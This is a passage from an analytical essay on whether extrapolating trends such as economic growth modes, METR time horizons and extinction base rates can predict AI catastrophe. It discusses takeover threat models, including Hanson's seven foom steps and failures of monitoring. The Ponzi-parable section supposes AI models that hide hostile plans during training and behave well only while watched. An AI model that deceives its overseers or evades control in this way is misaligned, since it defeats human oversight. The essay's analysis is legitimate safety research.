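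Growth since Hanson's forecast is a harder test. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Those nineteen years are about three times the new mode's 6.3-year doubling time, but the fair comparison is with the mixture of old and new modes. Over that period, world product should have grown about 2.7-fold by Hanson's preferred CES formula, or about 2.4-fold by the simple sum. Growth fell short of both, and the CES version did worse, even though Hanson preferred it and found growth rates to be the more reliable part. If the world is in the middle of a slow transition to six-year doublings, growth should have been picking up, but the doubling time got longer.

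Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode would start look worse. He assumed that the industrial era would contain as many doublings as an earlier era had. The CES version gave 1976 with farming as the guide and 1996 with hunting. Both years had already passed when he wrote, and nothing like a new growth mode had begun in either. Hanson concluded that the next transition might be overdue.

Eras may also have no typical number of doublings, and two earlier eras are too few to tell. Using brain growth as the guide moves the date to 2072. The simple sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 depending on the guide, and counting doublings slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Because these dates span almost 200 years, the method isn't much use for planning.

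A more basic problem is that there are few cases. The record contains two changes of economic mode, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third by treating the appearance of humans as the end of an era of brain growth, and a fourth by counting the appearance of animals with brains. In IEEE Spectrum he also suggests an earlier era in which the universe grew, though he admits that this is very speculative. Two or three speed-ups of similar size could be a coincidence, and nobody can collect more. Hanson claims only weak support from the pattern, but still thinks it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

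One possible explanation Hanson mentions for jumps in growth is that a new mode can't work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Before that point, something inside the old economy may already be growing at the new rate. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy still took around a century to double. He takes this as a weak hint that organised science drove the industrial mode. For the next mode, the closest example he could find was computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years, at least 25 times slower than a two-week doubling.

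### One smooth curve instead of steps

Other researchers have described the same history with a single curve on which growth speeds up all the time and no separate modes exist. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B,

where s and B are constants and B is above zero. Using figures back to 10,000 B.C., Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each time the economy doubles, then, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes about 68% as long. Start with the nineteen years that ended in 2019. The next doubling takes thirteen years, the one after that nine, then six, and the whole endless series adds up to only about forty-one years. A curve like this, called *hyperbolic*, therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, in this example around 2060.

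Roodman's full model also includes random shocks such as epidemics, and its median date for an explosion is 2047. The date is earlier because he starts from the size of the economy in 2019 rather than from its recent growth, which was much slower than the curve implies. He had hoped the shocks would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable, but the chance of avoiding one was about 1 in 10^69.

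These dates are not reliable as literal predictions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Hanson fitted a hyperbolic curve to world product, and the curve reached infinity in 2004. Roodman accepts that infinite output is impossible and treats the result as a sign of direction. He thinks output may still rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or the economy may collapse because growth has used up something the economy needs. In either case, he thinks the world is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

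Hanson prefers steps mainly because they fit better. His hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his step models. But each step model has eight adjustable numbers and a basic hyperbolic curve has three, so the step models were bound to have an advantage. Roodman reports that most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions. A well-calibrated model would place only a fifth of them there, so the historical series is smoother than his model predicts, perhaps because so much of it consists of estimates joined by assumption.

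Roodman has a stronger argument from theory. Once somebody has an idea, everyone can use it, so a larger economy with more people should find more ideas and grow faster. Acceleration is therefore easier to explain than steady growth, which standard models produce only when economists assume it. Output per person in the United States has nonetheless grown steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year. Roodman knows of no equally simple reason for this and suspects that the steadiness could be temporary. An economist who expected the steadiness to last would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, so the forecast depends heavily on which period of history the forecaster chooses to extend.

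Critics of the hyperbolic model find little support for it in the early figures. The estimates for years before about 1600 are so rough that almost any gentle curve fits them, and if anything a constant growth rate fits slightly better than a rising one. The critics agree that growth sped up a great deal between about 1600 and 1950, but that could have been a single acceleration, now over, rather than a step in a series or part of a curve that was always bending upward. On De Long's later estimates, the doublings since the time of Christ took about 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The first eight could be read as a smooth acceleration, but the last doubling took longer than the one before it, which could mean that the acceleration has stopped.

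Whether past growth sped up in steps or along a smooth curve matters less to the AI question than whether the Industrial Revolution was a one-off. Both models easily allow for another huge acceleration. Roodman observes that a series of ever faster modes would, like the smooth curve, head towards infinity if it continued. But if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, the growth record gives no particular reason to expect another acceleration, and the forecast of a sudden boom from AI would need its own argument, just as foom does.

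### Could one project do it alone?

Hanson's case against a lone AI project starts from the claim that complicated things improve smoothly. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each part may rely on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular advance in one technology makes the whole tractor only a little better. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that the world economy, which has more parts than anything else people have made, should improve most smoothly of all. World growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and he finds no invention that changed the growth figures much. He thinks that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which makes up less than a tenth of American output.

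This is good evidence about ordinary inventions but weaker evidence about AI, because Hanson himself thinks that machines able to do most human work would be one of the rare exceptions that change the growth rate. The remaining question is whether such machines will come from one brilliant idea or many modest ones. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His example is Douglas Engelbart's team, which built early computer tools but failed to take over anything with them. If AI develops the same way, no single team will own enough of the insights to leave everyone else behind. But Engelbart's team is only one case, and its tools could not invent things themselves, as machines able to do most human work might.

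The claim that the next transition will last about a decade is the least well supported part of Hanson's forecast. In IEEE Spectrum he says that each earlier transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The change to industry took a few centuries, perhaps a third of farming's 900-year doubling time, and a third of today's doubling time of 15 years is five years. But the change to farming took only a few millennia, when the previous doubling time was almost a quarter of a million years. If that meant 3,000 years, the same fraction of 15 years would be about ten weeks. Hanson acknowledges that a transition like the one to farming would be more sudden, and elsewhere in 2008 he wrote of a few years at most. The two past cases therefore support anything from ten weeks to several years, so it is optimistic to rely on a decade of warning.

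He also argues that large parts of the world took off together in each past transition. Some of his critics think this is plainly wrong. They say modern humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, and the other human species are gone except for some shared genes. Farming began among between a hundred thousand and a million people in Mesopotamia, and hardly any hunter-gatherers remain. The Industrial Revolution started with a few million people in Britain. Hanson himself had described the transitions in similar terms, writing in *Friendly Teams* that "humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming".

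The critics also complain that Hanson uses two standards for what counts as sudden. When he describes growth, a change is sudden if it is quick compared with the old doubling time. By that standard, farmers replaced hunters very suddenly, since several thousand years is only a few percent of the hunters' doubling time of 224,000 years. If an AI transition displaced people at the same relative pace, it could finish in less than a year.

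Fifteen years earlier, Hanson (2008) had answered the first of these complaints in *Outside View of Singularity*. He agrees that those who start a new growth mode gain an advantage over others, but argues that this advantage has shrunk with each transition. The first living things left no trace of any rival form of life. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a lot on everyone outside it. He concludes that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, far less than if an AI in a basement took over the world.

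Hanson gives three reasons why the advantage might have shrunk. One is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so the leaders have less time to outbreed the rest before they catch up. If a generation lasts 25 years, about 9,000 generations fit into a doubling of the hunting economy, 36 into a doubling of the farming economy and fewer than one into a doubling today. Hanson admits that this reason depends on the length of a generation, and with AI the trend could easily reverse. A program that can copy itself in an hour would go through more than 300 generations in a two-week doubling.

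Another reason is that information travels more easily than it used to. A genetic advantage can spread only if its carriers have more descendants than everyone else, but hunters could learn to farm from their neighbours, and a French manufacturer could copy a British machine. Hanson regards this as a fairly robust trend. A commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* replied that AI may not follow it, because a company can keep its code on its own servers, where rivals can't take it apart as they could a plough or a steam engine. We can learn more about whether AI will follow the trend by investigating how well AI companies keep their secrets than by studying how earlier technologies spread.

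Hanson's remaining reason is that people who depend on each other find it harder to push each other aside. A British manufacturer needed customers and suppliers abroad, so some of his gains went to them. Trade now connects the whole world, and an AI company buys its chips, electricity and data from many others. This dependence would restrain an AI project for as long as it needed to trade. Liron Shapira claims that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch, which implies that it would soon stop needing to trade.

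Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument never relied on farming or industry. When Hanson brought up Engelbart in 2008, Yudkowsky asked what set Engelbart apart from the two earlier occasions on which something had taken over the world, and added that he did not mean farming or industry. One of the two was the first molecule that could copy itself, some of whose copies were slightly better at copying. There was nothing for it to share its improvements with, because nothing else on Earth was improving. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to redesign itself would be a change of that size. Hanson did not dispute the history. He thinks that growth economists' ideas apply to such an AI as they do to earlier transitions, but the growth record can't be used to establish this, because it covers farming and industry.

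The critics seem right that earlier transitions began in small places and that the people who started them, or their descendants, often replaced everyone else. But Hanson also seems right that no single team has ever done it, and that the latest of the four transitions was the least one-sided. His trend towards smaller advantages is plausible, but it rests on only four cases, and nobody has quantified the advantage in any of them. The trend gives some reason to doubt that one laboratory will overpower the world in a few weeks.

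The growth record is less reassuring about what might happen to people in general. Farming spread through many communities with no one in charge, and the hunters still lost nearly all their land. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes a machine economy in which wages might fall too low for most people to live on, and humans would support themselves from property they own. He thinks robots who work and trade among us would be unlikely to exterminate us, but that is a prediction about their behavior and doesn't follow from the growth curves.

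## Which trends can be extrapolated, and when

Economic growth is only one trend that a forecaster could extend to advanced AI, and different trends lead to very different forecasts. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to answer the question Liron Shapira raised in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* about what rule allows anyone to extend a trend.

### The bomb on New York

Shapira imagines that the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York City, and someone asks whether this will kill every human being. To answer, he would work out what releasing that much energy does, and what happens to an economy that loses a region he puts at 300 miles across, rather than consult the history of growth modes. The explosion would change the economy in minutes, far faster than any transition in Hanson's record, but nobody would therefore doubt that the bomb could do what physics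 predicts.

Shapira suspects that we cheat when we decide that the growth record is irrelevant here, because we work through the causes first. If the causal analysis predicted that everyone would die within minutes, a defender of trends would say that economic models were never meant for freak events. If it predicted that the economy would be damaged but still running ten years later, the same person would estimate the recovery from past growth. Forecasters then never use the trend to correct the causal analysis, because they consult it only when the two roughly agree.

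This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that trends can replace causal judgment. But the bomb is an unusually favourable example for Shapira, because physicists understand nuclear bombs very well, partly because governments have set off more than 2,000 of them, including a Soviet one of about 50 megatons in 1961. A forecaster who knew no physics could observe that none of these came close to ending human life, and that a bomb twice as large as the biggest is a fairly short step beyond them. She would get the right answer by extending a trend, though a different one from economic growth. The example therefore shows that a forecaster needs some causal knowledge to choose a trend, but not how far to trust a causal analysis of a machine that nobody has built or tested.

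The best reply to Shapira is that trends can correct errors in detailed forecasts even when nobody can find the mistake. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, their average prediction was only 49 days. By the same ratio of actual to predicted time, a similar student who expects to need 30 days should plan for about 49, even if she can't say what will delay her.

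Shapira had considered this reply. He accepts that people should compensate for a known bias, but he doesn't see how that makes trends a good guide in general. He is right that it doesn't, but it does supply one rule of the kind he asked for. If a forecasting method has erred in the same direction many times, forecasters should adjust its next forecast by the usual error. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* quotes a stronger claim that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made in 1993: if people apply both methods with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". They were writing about decisions in organisations, which finish many projects and can compare the results with the plans.

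To use this rule against predictions of AI catastrophe, Hanson would need a record of similar predictions and how they turned out. He points to bursts of anxiety about automation, which he says have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s and were all mistaken. That record is much shorter than the one the psychologists had, and the worries were mostly about jobs. It gives some reason to discount a frightening story about machines but doesn't show by how much.

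### Popper, Goodman and the choice of reference class

Karl Popper took up Shapira's question long before the AI dispute. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticised thinkers who believed they had found laws of history and could use them to predict its course. He argued that they had mistaken trends for laws. A law states that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain result follows. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, such as the growth of a population over some centuries, and it lasts only while the conditions that produce it last. Popper warned that a trend which has held for hundreds or thousands of years can change within a decade. This soon happened to his own example, population growth, which began to slow in the 1960s after speeding up for centuries.

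Hanson claims no such law, so the simplest form of the charge doesn't apply to him. But given Popper's distinction, he still needs to state the conditions behind his trend and ask whether AI would change them. His reasons for expecting innovations to stay small, such as rivals copying whatever works, are causal claims, and they may not hold for a machine that can redesign itself.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even perfect data don't determine which pattern to extend. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he observes that finding one piece of copper that conducts electricity gives us more reason to think the next piece will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think the next man is. The evidence has the same form in both cases, so its form can't explain the difference.

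Goodman then invented the word *grue*. A thing is grue if people examine it before some future time t and it is green, or if they don't examine it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the green pattern, emeralds first examined after t will be green, and if we extend the grue pattern, they will be blue. The observations fit both patterns equally well. Goodman's solution was to prefer words like "green" because people have used them successfully in many past predictions.

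Every AI system so far has left humanity alive, but each also fits the description "leaves humanity alive unless it is strong enough to win". This description is not quite as contrived as grue, though a sceptic could compare the two. Some generals have obeyed the government until they had enough troops to replace it, whereas nobody can think of a reason for emeralds to change colour at time t. That precedent is only a reason to take the description seriously. Whether AI systems resemble such generals depends on their goals, which we can't determine from the record of weak systems alone.

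Deciding which past cases to count is also hard, for a reason that John Venn gave in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics apply to him, but they support opposite predictions about whether living in Madeira would help him. This is the *reference class problem*. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be common in one and rare in another.

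Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption who moved to Madeira, if enough of them had gone. For a superintelligent AI, the narrowest class is superintelligent AIs, which has no members, so a forecaster has to use a broader class, perhaps inventions, large organisations or new species. She can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose among these because none of them lies inside another.

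### The Ponzi scheme and its critics

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, made the case against careless extrapolation in a long parable. A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones until the new money runs out. In the parable, a spokesman for a company called Ponzi Pyramid urges an audience to invest with its founder, Bernie Bankman. His argument comes to this:

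1. Everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of what they had put in.
2. People should trust forecasts based on observation over forecasts based on theories about things nobody has seen.
3. The forecast that the next investors will also get 144% is based on observation alone.
4. The forecast that they will lose their money is based on a theory about Bankman's hidden motives and accounts.

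The spokesman concludes that the next investors will get 144%.

The Epistemologist, who speaks for Yudkowsky, accepts that Bankman has paid investors so far but denies that any forecast rests on observation alone. Nobody has observed the next investors being paid, or that past payments lead to future ones, so the spokesman needs a theory to connect them. His theory is that Bankman earns 20% a year honestly. The rival theory is that Bankman pays old investors with new investors' money. Both theories predict the payments seen so far, and nobody can directly observe either Bankman's honesty or his dishonesty.

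The Epistemologist chooses between them using other things he knows about the world. Reliably earning 20% a year is extremely difficult, while people who pay back small sums to attract larger ones are fairly common. He also denies that his theory is unscientific just because he can't say when the scheme will collapse. The claim that a coin always lands heads is bolder than the claim that it is fair, and easier to prove wrong, but that doesn't make it more likely.

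A character called the Scientist tries to rescue the spokesman's idea by extending observations only within their original context. He wouldn't expect Bankman to keep paying after a nuclear war, for example. The Epistemologist replies that deciding what counts as the same context also takes a theory, since someone could treat the years when Bankman attracts money and the year when he runs off with it as different contexts. Yudkowsky still thinks simple extrapolation is sometimes right. For example, physicists have measured the mass of the electron for a century and should expect the same value next year, because the electron has no known parts and no other evidence suggests a change.

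The parable then turns to AI, and someone argues that future models won't try to wipe out humanity because none has tried so far. Yudkowsky's characters reply that weak models may be unable to form such a plan, somewhat stronger ones may have learned in training not to talk about it, and still stronger ones may behave well because they know that people are watching. Good behaviour at any of these stages would be weak evidence of how a system that expected to win would behave.

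This argument succeeds against the spokesman, but the usual complaint is that nobody serious argues that way. A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay for the forum LessWrong looked for real examples and found none from 2024. Another replied that people argue this way whenever they dismiss extinction as a "hypothetical risk", and cited *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, as an example.

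According to the first reader, Barnett and colleagues instead consider the theory that AI systems have alien drives which only happen to produce helpful behaviour under normal conditions. They reason that if this were true, misbehaving systems should mostly misbehave in strange, inhuman ways. They find the reported misbehaviour mostly humanlike and count this as evidence against the theory. The same reader suggests two objections. An alien mind that wanted to persuade or threaten people would do it in human language, and some of what AI systems do really is strange. But this is a disagreement between two causal accounts of AI, and calling one side naive doesn't resolve it.

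Hanson also gives causal explanations for why innovations spread and why firms stay under control, and many AI researchers who doubt the catastrophe have their own views about how training shapes a model. This weakens the comparison with Bankman. Hardly any economist trusts Ponzi schemes, because investigators have exposed hundreds of them and understand why they collapse. No one has observed a scheming superintelligence, and machine learning experts disagree about whether to expect one.

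Other critics object that an ordinary investor could see through Bankman by using a better trend. Most people who offer unusually high and steady returns have turned out to be frauds, so she can conclude that Bankman probably is too, without a theory of his motives. This seems right, and it shows that people can reason from trends without being gullible. But she still has to decide that the record of similar offers is a better guide than Bankman's own, and that choice is common sense only because there have been so many frauds.

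### Three trends in AI and automation

Forecasters who want a trend for AI can choose among several. Hanson's automation scares are one. If three earlier scares came to nothing, what is the chance that the present one is right? Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives an answer for independent trials of the same kind, for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

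(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no successes in three trials, the estimated probability is 1/5, or 20%. This estimate is for machines automating all human labour, which people could survive, and the scares are neither independent nor of quite the same kind. But it is much higher than most people expect when they hear that every previous alarm was false. Three false alarms are too few to make it very unlikely that a fourth would be true.

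A second, far more famous trend is in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of the expert's time, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

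To calculate it, METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b were 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be two and a half hours.

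METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the growth of these horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The doubling time was at first about seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's figures, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, by early 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the same doubling time as the latest rate in METR's November 2026 update. By then, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

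Forecasts that extend the same data can differ widely depending on the period chosen. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 4,000 hours after two years, the equivalent of two years of full-time work. If the trend returns to doubling every seven months, the horizon reaches about 430 hours in that time, which is less than three months of work.

So far, caution has made forecasts less accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she published in January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. Within weeks METR measured another model at about 12 hours, and by November the leading models were near the top of her range. *METR Time Horizons* gives a causal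 reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share can't keep rising forever. The argument may prove correct, but the latest figures show no slowdown.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra's twelve-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and before adding longer tasks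 in November, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A more basic problem with the scale is that hours of human work may not measure difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they do. Tasks that take humans thirty minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumed, so the result casts more doubt on the early part of the series than on recent doublings.

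Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the series no longer reflects how well models do real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models do on tasks from their own staff. Naam compared these with the horizons that METR's method would imply for the same models, which he estimated from their scores on a general index of AI ability. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of almost 27 hours, which he compared with real-world estimates of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

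That gap is very large, though part of it may come from the comparison. Naam notes that his index may be a poor stand-in for METR's tests and that some tasks from staff may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% on them. But METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It also compares models with people new to a project, who need much longer than someone who knows the code.

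In their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article reports that the best models rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing tests within a year, which is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful. Either way, models are improving at work that needs judgment but are still much weaker at it than at coding.

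A third trend, the share of jobs that machines have taken over, has moved slowly. In a 2020 study, Keller Scholl and Hanson used expert ratings of how automated 832 American occupations were between 1999 and 2019. They found no sign that the kinds of jobs being automated had changed, and jobs that became more automated did not show unusual changes in pay or employment. The data end before ChatGPT, so the pattern may have changed since. A forecaster who extended it would expect AI to spread through the economy over many decades. For example, if AI did 5% of paid work today and gained one percentage point a year, it would take 45 years to reach half.

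The length of tasks that AI can complete could grow quickly while jobs change slowly, since employers have to reorganise work around a new tool and most jobs include tasks that METR doesn't test. The two series conflict only when someone uses them to predict the same thing. The software series seems more relevant to the foom scenario, because a company's AI could speed up the company's research long before it replaced many accountants or nurses. Slow changes in employment would then give little warning. The jobs series is more relevant to mass unemployment.

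Task length also shows that trend reasoning doesn't always favour the sceptics. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that if AI kept speeding up its own development at a compounding rate, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Hanson would object to extending that trend so far, but he would need to give a causal reason why it would stop.

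### Freitas-Groff's range of base rates

Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find out how much the choice of reference class matters by collecting many of them. For each class he estimated how often something comparable to extinction had happened, and combined the estimates using weights that he admits are partly intuitive. These are some of his results for the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
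|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills everyone | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% |

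The average for new species is about 1,200 times the average for known threats. The highest figure in the first row comes from the large animals that died out after humans reached their region. Someone who thinks AI will affect humans as humans affected mammoths can therefore cite a base rate, and so can someone who thinks of AI as one of many possible disasters.

The row for inventions shows how much depends on counting. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple frequency would be zero. Freitas-Groff starts instead from a standard assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, under which n harmless inventions leave an average extinction risk of

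0.5 / (n + 1)

for the next one. His lowest figure, 0.61%, is what this formula gives for 81 inventions, and his highest is what it gives for about seven. He counted both individual inventions and broad categories of them, which probably explains the difference. Grouping inventions into fewer categories makes the next one look ten times as dangerous, although nothing about the inventions has changed.

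He also asked what level of risk the record can rule out. If each invention had carried a 5.53% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving 81 inventions, the longest run he counted. Risks that large or larger are therefore hard to believe for a typical invention. A 1% risk per invention is still quite compatible with the record, since humanity would have had about a 44% chance of surviving all 81.

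By combining the classes in different ways, Freitas-Groff gets starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that AI will cause human extinction by 2070. Hanson's estimate of below 1% for AI doom fits within that range. Shapira's estimate of roughly 50% is far above it, though Shapira may count outcomes other than extinction. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a Pascal-style gamble on tiny probabilities, but that most classes don't support a risk above one half. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI will control are higher, between 5% and 60%.

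Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is informative. He also points out that the exercise shows which comparison a person has to accept to reach a high or low number. This last point seems the strongest. The combined range depends on his choice and weighting of classes, but anyone can use the table to see that most of the support for fearing extinction comes from the comparison with species. The next question is the causal one of whether AI systems will compete with people for land and resources as people competed with animals.

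### When a trend deserves weight

Yudkowsky would allow talk of "the outside view" only if there is just one defensible reference class and the new case resembles past cases as closely as they resemble each other. A prediction of when someone will finish their holiday shopping can meet this standard, because this year differs from earlier years about as much as those years differ from each other. No prediction about superintelligence can meet it. But the standard is too strict for most decisions. A doctor who followed it, for example, could never use statistics to advise an individual patient. A trend that falls short of the standard can still deserve some weight, and how much depends on four conditions.

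A trend is better evidence if it includes many independent instances. The students in the study of theses worked on separate projects, so one student's delay didn't make another's more likely. Hanson's growth record has at most four transitions. METR's chart has dozens of points, but a few companies built most of the models, often by improving their previous ones with methods they all know, so the chart is closer to one process measured many times. It is a reasonable basis for predicting the next doubling or two, but a poor one for the next ten.

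The causes of the trend also have to persist. A forecaster can check this by listing what has kept the trend going and asking whether the event she wants to predict would change any of it. *METR Time Horizons* does this for reinforcement learning. Hanson claims that no innovation lets one firm overpower the rest, and the most obvious development that could change the causes of that trend is an AI that does the research itself. A forecaster who doesn't know why a trend has held may still expect it to continue for a while, as people rightly expected the sun to keep rising before they understood the solar system. But she should be less confident about a future in which many other things have changed.

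A trend is useful for forecasting an outcome only if what it measures is closely connected to that outcome. Bankman really did pay his early investors, but whether the company could pay everyone depended on its accounts. A model can complete week-long coding tasks without being able to seize a power station. METR's series is more informative about automated AI research than about extinction, and Naam's figures suggest that even the connection with research is weaker than it appears from the chart. The good behaviour of today's models is evidence about stronger ones only if both behave well for the same reasons.

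Finally, a trend is much less useful if someone chose it after seeing where it led. The spokesman reports the investors who withdrew their money and leaves out those who are still waiting. Researchers track hundreds of measures of AI, and people tend to share the ones that rise most steeply, though sceptics can just as easily pick the ones that barely move. Forecasters can guard against this by naming the series and the prediction in advance, as Cotra did in January 2026, and then reporting the result even if they were wrong.

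Extinction adds a selection effect that no such precautions remove. People can review humanity's record only if humanity has survived, so anyone who looks back at 81 dangerous inventions will find that none caused extinction, whether the risk from each was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

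## What a causal argument for catastrophe must show

Humanity's past survival can't settle whether AI will cause human extinction, so people who expect that outcome need a causal argument. A frightening story isn't enough, even if every event in it could happen.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates a causal argument with a rocket. Alice has built the rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to arrive before it does. Alice can check each claim. If Bob is wrong about the speed, his argument fails, though the rocket may still miss for another reason.

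Bob has named his steps and given a reason for each that someone else can examine. A longer argument also needs to explain how its steps depend on one another, because one step may make the next almost certain or much less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar standard to arguments about AI. It outlines a path in which an AI system does serious damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people can't recover. It argues that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others, so each needs its own. For instance, proof that an AI can deceive its testers is little evidence that it could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

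### Hanson's seven takeover steps

In their 2024 debate, Robin Hanson told Liron Shapira that the foom scenario combines seven assumptions:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its abilities improve across many different fields.
4. It has goals and plans, and it acts on them.
5. It stops serving the people who made it or own it.
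6. Its values have changed from those of its makers.
7. No other AI notices its bid for power and opposes it.

Hanson finds each of these seven takeover steps somewhat unlikely, so he thinks all of them together are very unlikely. If the steps are independent and each has probability p, the whole scenario has probability p^7. At 50% per step, that is 0.8%, in line with Hanson's estimate of below 1%. At 80% per step it is 21%, and at 90% it is 48%. Shapira's estimate of roughly 50% would require about 91% per step.

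Two people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of about sixty if one gives each step a 50% chance and the other thinks each step is very likely. Raising the probability of each step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the estimate, and nobody could measure that difference for events like these.

Multiplying the seven separate probabilities is only correct if the steps are independent. In general,

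P(all seven) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × ... × P(7 given 1 to 6).

For the second step, a forecaster should ask how often people would fail to stop dangerous software if it had just become thousands of times more capable, rather than how often they fail now. That is much harder to imagine, and the answer could be very different.

### Splitting an outcome into steps

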